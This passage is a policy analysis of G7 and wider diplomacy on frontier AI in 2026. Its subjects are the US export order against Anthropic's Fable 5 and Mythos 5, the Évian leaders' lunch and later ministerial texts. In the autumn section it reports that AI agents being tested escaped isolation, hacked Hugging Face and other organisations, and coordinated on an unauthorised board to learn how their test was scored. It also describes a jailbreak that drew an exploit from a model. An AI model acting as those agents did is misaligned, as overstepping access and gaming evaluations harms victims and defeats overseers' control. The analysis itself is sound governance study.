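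The move also changes what governments ask. Finance officials can make banks harder to attack, and they may want banks to have early access to Mythos to find their own weaknesses, but they have no authority over Anthropic's tests or its choice of users. If the finance track takes over the subject, the G7 may become better at withstanding a dangerous model without gaining more influence over whether a developer releases one.

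France's economy ministry ran both the finance and digital tracks in 2026, so it could have raised a concern from the finance meeting at the digital meeting ten days later. The digital ministers' declaration refers to work by the health, employment, competition and cybersecurity groups, but not to the finance track.

### Too thin, or prudently short?

Boursorama's *Protection des mineurs, IA et impact énergétique* (2026), an AFP report, has "accord a minima" (a minimal deal) in its headline and calls the declaration relatively cautious. That description is fair on secure AI, because the ministers acknowledged that AI could help people develop weapons but asked nothing specific of the companies whose models might provide that help.

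Kratsios had argued for restraint at the Montréal meeting in December 2025. He warned against "undue regulatory burdens" but added that complete deregulation would not deliver the full benefits of AI either, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. There is also a practical argument for restraint, since Mythos had been out for less than two months and a rule written around it could easily have been a bad one. A ban on public release above some score in hacking tests would not have affected Mythos, while a ban on any deployment would have taken it away from defenders. A better rule would have to define who counts as a defender, who checks, and how long defenders should have the model before others do. Seven governments could hardly have settled this in five rounds of talks that also covered three other subjects.

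The ministers did not need a new rule, because the Hiroshima code, which all seven governments had endorsed, already covers tests for hacking abilities and the sharing of information about dangerous capabilities. They could have asked the developers of models like Mythos to apply these two passages and explain publicly how they had done so. If the United States had refused even that, France could have put the request in a chair's statement. The criticism that the text was too thin is therefore convincing, although a repeated request would still have left the decision with Anthropic.

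The United States acted alone a few days later. On 2 June, the White House published an executive order that addressed the dangers of the most advanced models but set no mandatory rules for developers, according to Scott (2026) in *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift*.

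## The Évian summit and its lunch with AI executives

The G7 leaders met in Évian-les-Bains, on the French shore of Lake Geneva, from 15 to 17 June 2026, less than three weeks after the digital ministers adopted their declaration in Paris. On the last day they had lunch with the heads of about a dozen AI companies. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) gives the official theme as "Ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence". But five days before the lunch, the United States had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models, and the other governments came to Évian wanting that access back.

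### Three days from release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of cyber defenders in Project Glasswing.

Before the launch, Anthropic had done much of what safe-deployment commitments usually require. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), its own teams, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Anthropic warned at the launch that no safeguard was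 perfect and that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 so that it identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their report reached the US government. Officials tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and Anthropic says they never told it why, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. The administration, however, says the company failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). At 5.21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched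 the models off for everyone.

Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws and that every model tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. It also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, examined the safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

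No one had agreed on how serious a jailbreak must be before a developer has to withdraw a model, so the government could treat the Amazon report as grounds for a recall while Anthropic could treat it as a minor finding. Anthropic argued that the government's standard, if applied to every company, would halt essentially all new releases.

### What kind of order it was

The order of 12 June was a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Lutnick told Anthropic to submit "an application for an individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any country or to any foreign person anywhere, according to a passage quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). News reports often called the order a ban. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) instead describes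 it as an executive order signed by President Trump, perhaps because the White House had published one on AI ten days earlier.

Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. US export rules allow the Commerce Department to privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly about sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

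Lutnick relied on two provisions described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation covers exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) confirms that Lutnick named this danger in the letter, but he did not explain why officials thought these two models posed it.

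The order also covered people inside the United States. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national there counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this rule applies to someone who only uses a model. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or source code. Commerce had treated remote access to cloud software as outside the export rules in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, which companies still rely on.

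The government's best reply is probably that access to a model allows distillation, in which someone trains a new model on a huge number of the original's answers and can transfer some of its abilities. But the same rules exempt compiled software from deemed exports, even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it. The breadth of the order is even harder to justify, because the regulation on military intelligence applies to a defined set of countries, while Lutnick's letter treated Canadians and Germans like Russians.

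The order soon faced challenges in Congress and in court. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether models still on sale had the same abilities. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the export control bureau told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review.

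Unlike any G7 text on AI, this order legally bound a named developer, which complied within hours. But if Anthropic had been able to identify its American users, it could lawfully have kept Fable 5 running for all of them without fixing the flaw in its safeguards.

### Who proposed what at the lunch

Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind attended, as did the heads of Salesforce, Mistral, Cohere and Meta's AI work. The French hosts also invited smaller firms from other G7 members and one from India. Kirton counts this as only the second formal session between G7 leaders and company executives at a summit, after one on the internet at Deauville in 2011. Trump brought Lutnick and the secretaries of state and the Treasury, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026), so both the man who had signed the order and the head of the company that had received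 it were present.

The lunch was private, and much of what the public knows about it comes from anonymous sources.

| Speaker | Proposal or remark | Source of the account |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | An international forum to agree on standards for testing models | Press reports of his remarks, and an OpenAI executive speaking on the record |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | A coalition led by the United States to shape rules and standards | Two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting |
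| Mark Carney, Canada | The United States could lead such a coalition | One of these two people |
| Mark Carney, Canada | Altman's forum would resemble the Financial Stability Board | An unnamed OpenAI official |
| Emmanuel Macron, France | A platform on which democracies set common standards | His own press conference |
| Ursula von der Leyen, European Commission | Europe's use of the best American models is in both sides' interest | Her quoted remarks at the lunch |
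| Friedrich Merz, Germany | Close coordination with Washington, and access for all countries | His quoted remarks the same day |

Newsday (2026) reported that Altman said countries needed an "international forum" to draw up guardrails and that safety should not be left to technology companies. ICT Business' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group* reported that he wanted the forum to set globally accepted standards for testing. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters afterwards that governments and companies were "coalescing" around a forum for democratic countries, led by the United States. He added that standards could be a "pathway" to continued access to frontier models, which appealed to those who had just lost access.

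The account of the coalition is weaker because it relies on two people who were not authorised to discuss the meeting, as Nicol-Schwarz (2026) reported for CNBC. Amodei's version reportedly had three parts: structured access to frontier models, trade in chips and critical components that excludes China, and joint responses to the risks of AI in cybersecurity, bioterrorism and intelligence. Structured access means someone decides who may use a model and on what conditions.

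The accounts of the forum and the coalition may well describe the same conversation. OpenAI's staff credit Altman with the idea, while CNBC's sources credit his competitors. Axios asked other companies at the lunch what the participants had discussed but got no immediate reply.

The Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018, coordinates financial regulators but does not make law. His comparison to it needs similar caution, because Semafor heard of the remark only from the OpenAI official, whose company gains if a former central banker appears to endorse its proposal. Carney's public comments that week had a different emphasis. On his way to Évian he told reporters that the Anthropic affair showed a need to "build out and diversify", and in a speech in Dublin he said that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI". The leaked remarks alone make Canada look more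 content with American leadership than Carney sounded in public, although a country can accept that leadership for now and still build alternatives.

Macron gave the fullest account on the record. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026), he says that governments must regulate frontier models better to keep them from authoritarian regimes and from people who threaten cybersecurity, but adds that "the answer cannot be a lack of cooperation between democracies". He doesn't name the American order, though the events of that week made the reference clear. He also says that the leaders agreed to build a platform for common standards and shared information about security risks, and that ministers planned to complete the work in September. He didn't say who would lead, whereas Lehane said the United States would.

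### What the leaders put in writing

The G7 leaders address frontier models in one paragraph of their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth*. They ask finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and potential risks of AI, including those for finance, productivity and jobs. They ask the G7 cyber expert group, which brings together financial authorities, to share more information and identify best practices "as appropriate". They also encourage cybersecurity agencies to keep talking to other G7 groups.

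All of these requests go to officials. Technology companies appear once, in a list of groups the finance ministers should coordinate with, and a company that declines to take part breaks no promise. The paragraph does not mention testing before release, safeguards or withholding a model, and it sets no date for the officials to report back. News reports made it sound firmer than it is. The Straits Times wrote that the leaders would task officials with "assessing" the effects of frontier models, but the request is for discussion, which officials can fulfil by holding a meeting.

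Elsewhere in the same statement, in a passage about energy and other commodities, the leaders call on all countries "to avoid arbitrary export restrictions". This is no real evidence that the United States had agreed to criticism of its order, although it looks like a rebuke because it came five days after Lutnick's letter.

In their call on a safer digital space for minors, the G7 leaders say that research and policymaking benefit from "impartial evaluations and common standards in assessments methodologies" for AI models, and they promise to support such evaluations. They give the purpose as evaluating the "impact on minors' safety". In his July assessment of the summit, Bitter writes that the leaders unanimously agreed to the evaluations and standards, but he omits this purpose, which makes the commitment sound very much like Altman's forum. The passage would cover a test of whether a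 chatbot encourages self-harm in teenagers, but not a test of whether a model can break into a bank.

The call on minors is nevertheless the stronger text. The leaders write that digital service providers "must implement effective detection and removal measures" against images of child abuse, and describe the ban on such material as a non-negotiable principle in developing and deploying AI. They ask their ministers to assess progress by the end of the year. "Must" has no legal force in a G7 text, but the United States agreed to the word and to the deadline. The growth statement does not use "must" or set a deadline for frontier models.

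### The trusted partners scheme

The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, under which the United States would let chosen countries or companies use the models restricted by its order, mainly to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks. Reuters reported the idea on 16 June, the day before the lunch. Diplomatic sources told The National that anyone who wanted to keep China from catching up should want trusted partners to exchange innovations.

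Macron led the talks on the scheme, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026) describes the scheme as an emerging compromise that would let Washington keep a powerful hacking tool from its adversaries while Europe used it to protect its energy, water and health networks. Macron said afterwards that he expected progress within weeks, according to Internazionale's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026). But neither the growth statement nor the call on minors mentions the scheme, and the public accounts do not explain its main terms, including who would choose the partners, what a partner would have to do in return, and whether Washington could remove one.

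Lutnick used the same phrase in a second letter to Anthropic on 26 June, nine days after the lunch. He wrote that "certain trusted partners" could have Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic described the partners, which were listed in an annex, as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, so the letter did not give access to the governments that had asked for it at Évian. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained under the controls. On the same day, at the US government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group, also called trusted partners, and told the government who was taking part.

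The G7 scheme lost its most urgent purpose on 30 June, when Commerce withdrew the controls on both models. From the next day, users around the world could return to Fable 5 without any government vouching for them. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to the approved American organisations. It no longer needed a licence to include its other Glasswing partners, some of them abroad, but said it was still coordinating with the US government on their access. Washington therefore still had influence over who could use the model after the legal order ended. Two weeks later, Bitter still referred to the partner programme only as a reported initiative.

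### How the restriction ended

Anthropic negotiated the end of the restriction with the US government. The two sides met on 15 June, with Lutnick joining by telephone from the summit, but reached no agreement. Talks continued almost daily. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

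Lutnick wrote on 30 June that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn," according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models.

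Anthropic published more detailed commitments. When a new model materially advances the frontier in an area relevant to national security, the company will give government partners early access to the model and its safeguards so they can test both before a broad release. It will also tell them about significant jailbreaks and provide staff and computing power for joint research. The government had already tested Fable 5 before its launch, so some of this continues earlier work.

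Anthropic also began drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave an attacker capabilities well beyond those of existing tools, worked for many kinds of attack, required little effort to use, or was easy to find. If such a scale had existed on 12 June, the two sides could at least have argued about a score. But the proposed scale only guides how quickly a developer responds to a jailbreak, and includes no rule for when the developer must withdraw a model.

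The table compares these commitments with the two Évian texts.

| | Growth statement | Call on minors | Anthropic's commitments of 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who promised what | Leaders asked officials to discuss AI and share information | Leaders promised to support research, and told companies what they must do to protect children | Anthropic promised the US government early access for tests before broad release |
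| Who checks | Nobody named | Ministers, by the end of 2026 | Government evaluators |
| What follows a breach | Nothing | Nothing under the call itself; national law may impose penalties | No stated penalty, but Commerce could try to restrict exports again |

In June, therefore, only the US government received new promises about testing frontier models, and it obtained them by shutting off a commercial product. Its allies gain some protection if American evaluators find a dangerous flaw before a worldwide release. But they have no right to see the results, and Anthropic has no obligation to them if it skips a test.

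It isn't clear why the administration relented. Several outlets cited industry criticism and the fear that foreign competitors would gain ground while an American model was offline, but The Next Web notes that officials have not confirmed this analysis. Pressure from the allies at Évian may have helped, but the exemption nine days after the lunch covered only American organisations, which suggests that allied pressure was not the administration's first concern.

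### What the leaders gained by talking informally

The G7 almost certainly could not have agreed on a joint text about releasing frontier models at Évian. Sherpas settle most of the wording before a summit, the order was five days old, and in May the United States had been unwilling to discuss regulating "industry players". A lunch required no agreement, so American officials could hear a proposal for global standards without having to accept or veto it. Lehane said afterwards that the United States would lead the work. Four months earlier, in New Delhi, the White House's technology adviser had rejected centralised oversight of AI.

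The informal setting also let the leaders question the people who knew most about the models. Kirton made the strongest case for this the day before the lunch. He wrote that none of the leaders was an expert on AI and that the release of Mythos had shocked them all. He argued that the executives would be able to tell Trump, with more authority on the subject than any European politician, that the United States could not protect its own networks without help from its allies. They would also be able to tell all the leaders that companies would prefer one common set of rules to eight different ones.

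The other advantage was speed. Within five days of the order, the leaders had met the company concerned and, by Macron's account, agreed on a platform and a date for ministers to continue. Organisations with formal procedures rarely move this quickly. A government might also reasonably prefer an early discussion of standards to a weak text, because officials tend to copy weak wording into the next declaration once their leaders have agreed on it.

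### What they lost

Without an agreed record, nobody can establish what the participants accepted. A forum for testing standards, a coalition on chips and access, a platform for democracies and a list of trusted partners are different things. A testing standard could become a duty on developers if governments enacted it, while a list of partners mainly determines who may use a model. A participant could leave Évian supporting any one of these and later deny having supported the others.

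Lutnick's letter shows how much even a poor written record matters. He sent it privately and gave few reasons, but once Bloomberg published it, members of Congress could ask which provisions he relied on, and a customer could ask a judge to overturn it. Canadian members of parliament who want to know whether Carney accepted American leadership on AI have only an anonymous remark, which he can confirm, deny or ignore.

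Macron announced a plan for a September meeting, but no adopted text required ministers to hold it or to report on testing. Wars in Iran and Ukraine dominated the summit, yet the leaders still adopted a text on child safety and gave their ministers a deadline, so they could have done the same for testing.

The leaders bargained over access instead of safe-deployment commitments, which is the most serious loss for anyone who wants such commitments. Von der Leyen praised American efforts to make companies act responsibly when they introduce powerful models, but she mainly asked that European companies and citizens be able to use them. Merz wanted the technology to be available to all countries. In the French parliament, the deputy Paul Midy asked what people would say if Trump could decide whether France's Rafale fighter jets took off (Assemblée nationale, *Accès à Fable 5*). In these remarks,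 none of the three asked a developer to run a further test or hold a model back. Governments have little leverage to ask a developer for stricter conditions while they are pleading for its product.

Defenders of the lunch have a good answer to part of this, which is that access is itself a matter of safety for a hospital or power company that has to defend its network. Access could also give governments a means of enforcement that the G7 has never had. If a model had to pass a common test before any trusted partner could receive it, a developer that skipped the test would lose customers across the G7. Lehane may have meant something like this when he described standards as a pathway to access. He could equally have meant that countries receiving a model must secure their computers and vet their users, which would not constrain the developer's decision to release it.

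France could have reduced these losses with little diplomatic friction. The leaders were already asking finance ministers to discuss frontier models, and France could have proposed adding testing standards and a date to that request. If the United States had refused, France could still have listed the proposals made at the lunch in a chair's summary. The closest thing to such a summary was Macron's opening remarks at his press conference, in which he did not mention testing.

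## The G7's return to frontier AI in autumn 2026

At Évian in June, the G7 leaders mostly bargained over who could use the best American models. Over the summer, developers disclosed that their own models had entered other people's computers without permission. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated the attack and reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack, METR found. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations. In September it disclosed a fourth hacking incident, Reuters reported. OpenAI also disclosed that month that its agents had probed US government websites.

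The promises governments had discussed until then did not address the Hugging Face case. The attack happened while OpenAI was testing its agents, so a promise to test before release would not have prevented it. Limiting access to trusted users would not have helped either, because no outsider was misusing the agents. A useful promise would have covered how a developer isolates its models during tests and whom it tells if they escape.

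A UN-backed panel of scientists warned on 21 September that current safeguards were "unravelling" after the attack, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The incidents gave governments a reason to hurry. But Macron had already announced in June that ministers would continue the Évian talks in September, so some of the autumn's diplomacy would probably have happened anyway.

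### September: Canada's meeting and the Call for Control

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, brought together like-minded ministers on 18 September to strengthen cooperation on AI safety. Few details are public, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) mentions the meeting in only half a sentence, without naming the participants or an outcome.

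France was also seeking agreement that month. Its digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, later told the French Senate that she had held ministerial meetings in September and October to win support for a high-level G7 group on frontier AI, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), citing Politico Europe. But Jiji Press called the October meeting the first gathering of the G7 digital ministers since May, so the September talks were probably informal. France may have held them at or around Solomon's meeting.

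On 21 September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the UN General Assembly in New York. They made three demands, which Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) summarises:

- mandatory safety tests for frontier models;
- shared reporting of incidents;
- possibly, a UN-backed institution to oversee these models.

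*Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), an AFP report in The Jakarta Post, describes the leaders as urging "binding safety measures". This goes well beyond the G7 texts from Kananaskis to Évian, in which the governments asked for no compulsory tests. But the Call is not binding, so a signatory that wants mandatory tests still has to pass a law.

Canada is the only G7 member that certainly signed, since Solomon's department confirms that Prime Minister Carney did. Early press reports disagree on whether France signed. Macron pressed for stronger controls at the UN the next day, and in November he cited the Call with approval, but neither proves that he signed. The United States and China, the two governments with the most power over frontier developers, were absent, as was Britain.

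Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. According to Aguirre, they called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Two leading American developers were thus asking for more international coordination than their government would accept, though a common standard is less burdensome for a company than a compulsory test.

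Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the appeals but thought them too weak. He wants every country to license AI companies before they develop a system and again before they release it, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself. He also wants countries to bar companies from their markets if they fail basic safety requirements. Most governments could carry out only part of this programme. Norway, for example, can ban a model from its market but can't require a licence to train one in California. A ban would also deprive Norwegian hospitals and power companies of the defensive tools that governments had been anxious to get back in June.

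### October: a partnership and an exercise

Solomon was in London on 13 October to renew Canada's partnership with Britain on AI security, which dates from May 2024. The two governments will regularly exchange information on what frontier models can do and how to evaluate them, and will work on compatible security standards. They committed only to "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They plan to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with Australia, New Zealand and the United States.

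This modest arrangement could be more useful in practice to Canada than its signature on the Call. Britain's AI Security Institute sometimes learns about a model's abilities before the public does, as it did when it tested Fable 5 before release. Canada could now hear about a dangerous model early, if Britain's agreement with the developer lets Britain share the results. The partnership gives neither institute the right to examine a model.

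The G7 finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok on 15 October, alongside the annual gathering of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They agreed to hold tabletop exercises on cyberattacks that use frontier AI, according to The Straits Times' *G-7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyberattacks*. In a tabletop exercise, officials discuss how they would respond to an invented crisis. For example, the organisers might tell them that an AI agent has found a flaw in payment software shared by a dozen banks, then add complications to see who calls whom and who has the authority to stop payments.

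The IMF had warned that week that an AI-enabled attack on a critical service at a financial institution could undermine confidence. A deputy governor of the Bank of England said on the day of the meeting that banks could no longer assume their defences were immune. A Japanese finance ministry official said that the exercises would test existing procedures and help the authorities revise their manuals. Finance ministries and central banks will take part, and private financial institutions may join some exercises.

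The official did not include AI developers among the possible participants. That would be a serious omission if the exercise involved an agent that had escaped from a developer's test, because the developer might be the only one able to switch it off. Participating officials would learn how to protect a bank, but not how quickly they could reach the right person at OpenAI or what they could do if the company refused to act.

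Still, the exercises are the most concrete decision any G7 ministers made on frontier AI that autumn. At Évian, the leaders had asked finance ministers to "further discuss" AI, and four months later the ministers had a plan. Their deputies had prepared the idea and might have done so without the leaders' request. The plan avoided the usual obstacle because it required nothing of American companies.

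### What the digital ministers discussed on 20 October

The G7 digital ministers met online on 20 October to discuss frontier AI and the protection of minors. Five guest countries joined the discussion on minors. The G7 members and the OECD discussed AI without them, and 春夏冬 lists no company among the participants. The meeting led to a chair's statement on AI, which 春夏冬 describes from the Japanese government's provisional translation.

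In the statement, France names cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop a model. It also names misuse by malicious actors, for cyberattacks or for developing chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. The ministers' May declaration had already recognised these kinds of misuse. Its passage on risks also mentioned design flaws, but not loss of control. The summer's incidents are the most likely reason for the addition.

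In May, the ministers had also not addressed the release of models. In October, according to the chair's statement, they discussed measures that providers of frontier models could take to identify, assess and reduce risks at every stage, including before and during deployment and placement on the market. The Hiroshima code has covered the same stages in firmer language since 2023. Under the code, developers *should* test their models before release, whereas the chair's statement only records a discussion of what they *could* do. A critic of a developer that released an untested model could therefore cite the code, but would find little to cite in the chair's statement.

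France adds that the discussion showed members' domestic approaches to be converging. This seems optimistic, because in May the United States was unwilling even to discuss regulating "industry players". Convergence is more plausible in technical work, since testing institutes in several member countries already run joint tests.

France calls for G7 members to coordinate how they identify risks and share information about them. Jiji Press reported that the ministers discussed rapid reporting and response when a cyberattack involves advanced AI, and that they agreed to consider common methods for assessing risks. The usefulness of rapid reporting depends a lot on who has to report. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, but OpenAI didn't conclude until the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible. If the rules had required only developers to report, governments would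 have heard nothing from OpenAI before then, so they would have needed a report from the victim as well.

Governments can share only the information they have been given, and to obtain it France suggests that G7 members collaborate voluntarily with developers and independent experts. They would use the work of existing bodies, such as the network of government testing institutes, the international and European standards organisations, an OECD working party on AI governance and the Hiroshima reporting framework. 春夏冬 argues that this benefits Japan, because Japan already runs much of the Hiroshima process, whereas a new body would have started a contest over its design and leadership. However, the G7 would also inherit the weaknesses of these bodies, since the institutes still depend on developers' permission and the OECD does not verify companies' answers.

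### Why France issued the text alone

France wanted more than a chair's statement, but Le Hénanff told the Senate that the United States was not ready to join the other six members in a joint statement. She said it wanted to follow its own approach and had asked the others to wait for the results of its own assessment. France therefore published only its own account of the meeting.

An unnamed White House official gave Politico Europe a different explanation, calling the French proposal a vaguely defined framework and saying the administration was concerned about unnecessary bureaucracy. The official also pointed to Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which is supposed to bring government and industry together to speed up innovation and the safe deployment of models. Three weeks before the ministers met, six American technology companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House on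 internal controls and outside auditors.

The complaint about vagueness has some merit, because France described the high-level group in two ways. Le Hénanff told the Senate that the group would test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. According to the chair's statement, it would help the G7 tracks coordinate, for instance when a serious, fast-moving development in frontier AI affects several of them. Testing models requires engineers, computing power and access from developers, while coordinating tracks mainly requires senior officials who can be reached quickly. France may have described the milder, coordinating role hoping to keep the United States in the talks.

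The complaint about bureaucracy is weaker, at least against the milder version. The G7 already has four channels that each deal with part of the problem, and France lists them in a footnote to the statement. The table also shows what each would probably do if an AI agent broke into a company that serves banks in several countries.

| Channel | Who takes part | Likely task after such an attack |
|---|---|---|
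| Digital and Technology Working Group | Officials from the digital track | Ask the developer and the testing institutes what the model can do |
| Cybersecurity Working Group | National cybersecurity agencies and centres | Share technical signs of the attack and warn other possible victims |
| Cyber Expert Group | Cyber experts from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities | Find out which banks depend on the company and keep payments running |
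| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | Officials from the foreign affairs track | Deal with other governments, especially if a state might be behind the attack |

Nobody in this arrangement is responsible for the whole incident. The cybersecurity agencies might know several hours before the central banks which software the agent had attacked, and the foreign ministries might suspect a hostile state when the digital officials already knew that the agent came from a developer's test. A small group with members from all four could prevent such confusion at little cost. It would have no power over the developer, so the United States would give up very little by agreeing to it.

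The chair's statement lists the group only as one of several options that members could consider, and they did not create it. Le Hénanff said that France would return to the talks in December, the last month of its presidency, and would meanwhile pursue the matter in Europe through INESIA, France's institute for evaluating AI, and Inria, its public research institute for computing. If the talks fail again, the United States will decide from January whether the group returns to the agenda.

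### November: one text with the United States and one without

At their meeting in Paris on 9 and 10 November, the G7 foreign ministers held a session on frontier AI with invited partners, including Saudi Arabia's foreign minister. The participants discussed how frontier models affect international security and how countries could coordinate better on the risks, according to Arab News' *Saudi FM takes part in G7 session on AI*.

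This time the United States agreed to a common text. The G7's *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Paris* (2026) is in the name of all seven foreign ministers and the European Union's foreign policy chief, and it has a separate heading for AI. According to a summary of this part in the Turkish report *G7 dışişleri bakanları Paris'te yapay zeka yönetişiminde güvenliğin altını çizdi*, the ministers want companies and others to develop AI safely and securely, with people at the centre, and they want stronger security and resilience in global AI governance. They warn that hostile states and other malicious actors could use advanced models for cyberattacks and crime, or to develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities.

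Nuclear capabilities were missing from the list in the digital ministers' May declaration and from the chair's statement in October. The foreign ministers also named states as possible culprits, which fits a declaration mostly about Russia, Iran and other security threats. By focusing on hostile users, they could agree on a danger without saying much about how American companies run their tests. As in May, the declaration covered AI but imposed no duty on developers.

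Macron convened governments and companies for the Paris call on 9 November, the first day of the foreign ministers' meeting. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, the Évian lunch and the Call for Control among the efforts it builds on. It also reuses some of the chair's statement, in which France wrote in October that frontier models cross borders in their development, deployment and impact, and that their risks are therefore global by nature. The Paris call, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have signed, contains almost the same sentence.

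The signatories want a clear and predictable regulatory framework, quick results on incident reporting and verification, and rigorous standards for evaluation. Governments, researchers and developers commit to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Libnanews also reports that evaluations should cover both malicious use and loss of control, and that the results will go into a public directory unless they are sensitive. The directory would let a customer or a foreign regulator compare two models directly, which the Hiroshima reports rarely allow. But somebody will have to decide which results are too sensitive to publish, and those from tests for hacking or weapons skills are the most likely to stay secret.

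The Paris call also casts some doubt on the idea that the United States was the only obstacle. Governments could sign it without American consent, yet Canada was the only other G7 government to do so at first. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, took part in the meeting and offered the expertise of his country's AI Security Institute. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for more exchanges on risk assessment. The governments that did not sign at first may only have needed more time, since the list remained open. Some may also find it convenient for the United States to be the one that refuses.

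### From the G7 to the G20

The G20 is another possible forum. Its members include China and India as well as the G7 countries, so a G20 text on testing could reach the Chinese developers that no G7 text covers. It otherwise shares the G7's weaknesses, because it also works by consensus, cannot make law and lets the country holding the presidency set much of the agenda.

The United States has the G20 presidency in 2026 and hosts the leaders' summit in December. After Trump's speech to the UN in September, his government is unlikely to use the summit to propose common rules for developers. It would accept a text on innovation or adoption much more easily, as the AI summit in New Delhi showed in February.

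Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham promised at the UN to make AI central to it. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada says Britain aims to deliver on AI's potential for good and deal with its risks. Libnanews reports that the British government wants to advance international standards and encourage uses such as treatments for cancer and dementia. Neither account mentions a demand on developers. A programme this broad could end up like the Kananaskis text, which was nearly all about AI's benefits.

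Britain will have some influence in 2027 because it will chair the G20. The United States will chair the G7 that year and could leave frontier AI out of the programme, but it can't do that at the G20. The United States or China could still refuse to consent to a G20 text. Britain would then have to choose between a weak common text and its own chair's statement, much as France did in October.

### What the formal meetings added

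The guests at the Évian lunch had more power than the digital ministers, but they wrote almost nothing about frontier models beyond a request for officials to talk. In October the ministers had a programme, a specific proposal to consider and a presidency responsible for reporting the discussion, so the public has an official account of which risks they discussed. It also knows that France proposed a group and that the United States would not support a joint text. Le Hénanff could explain the failure to the Senate and answer senators' questions about it.

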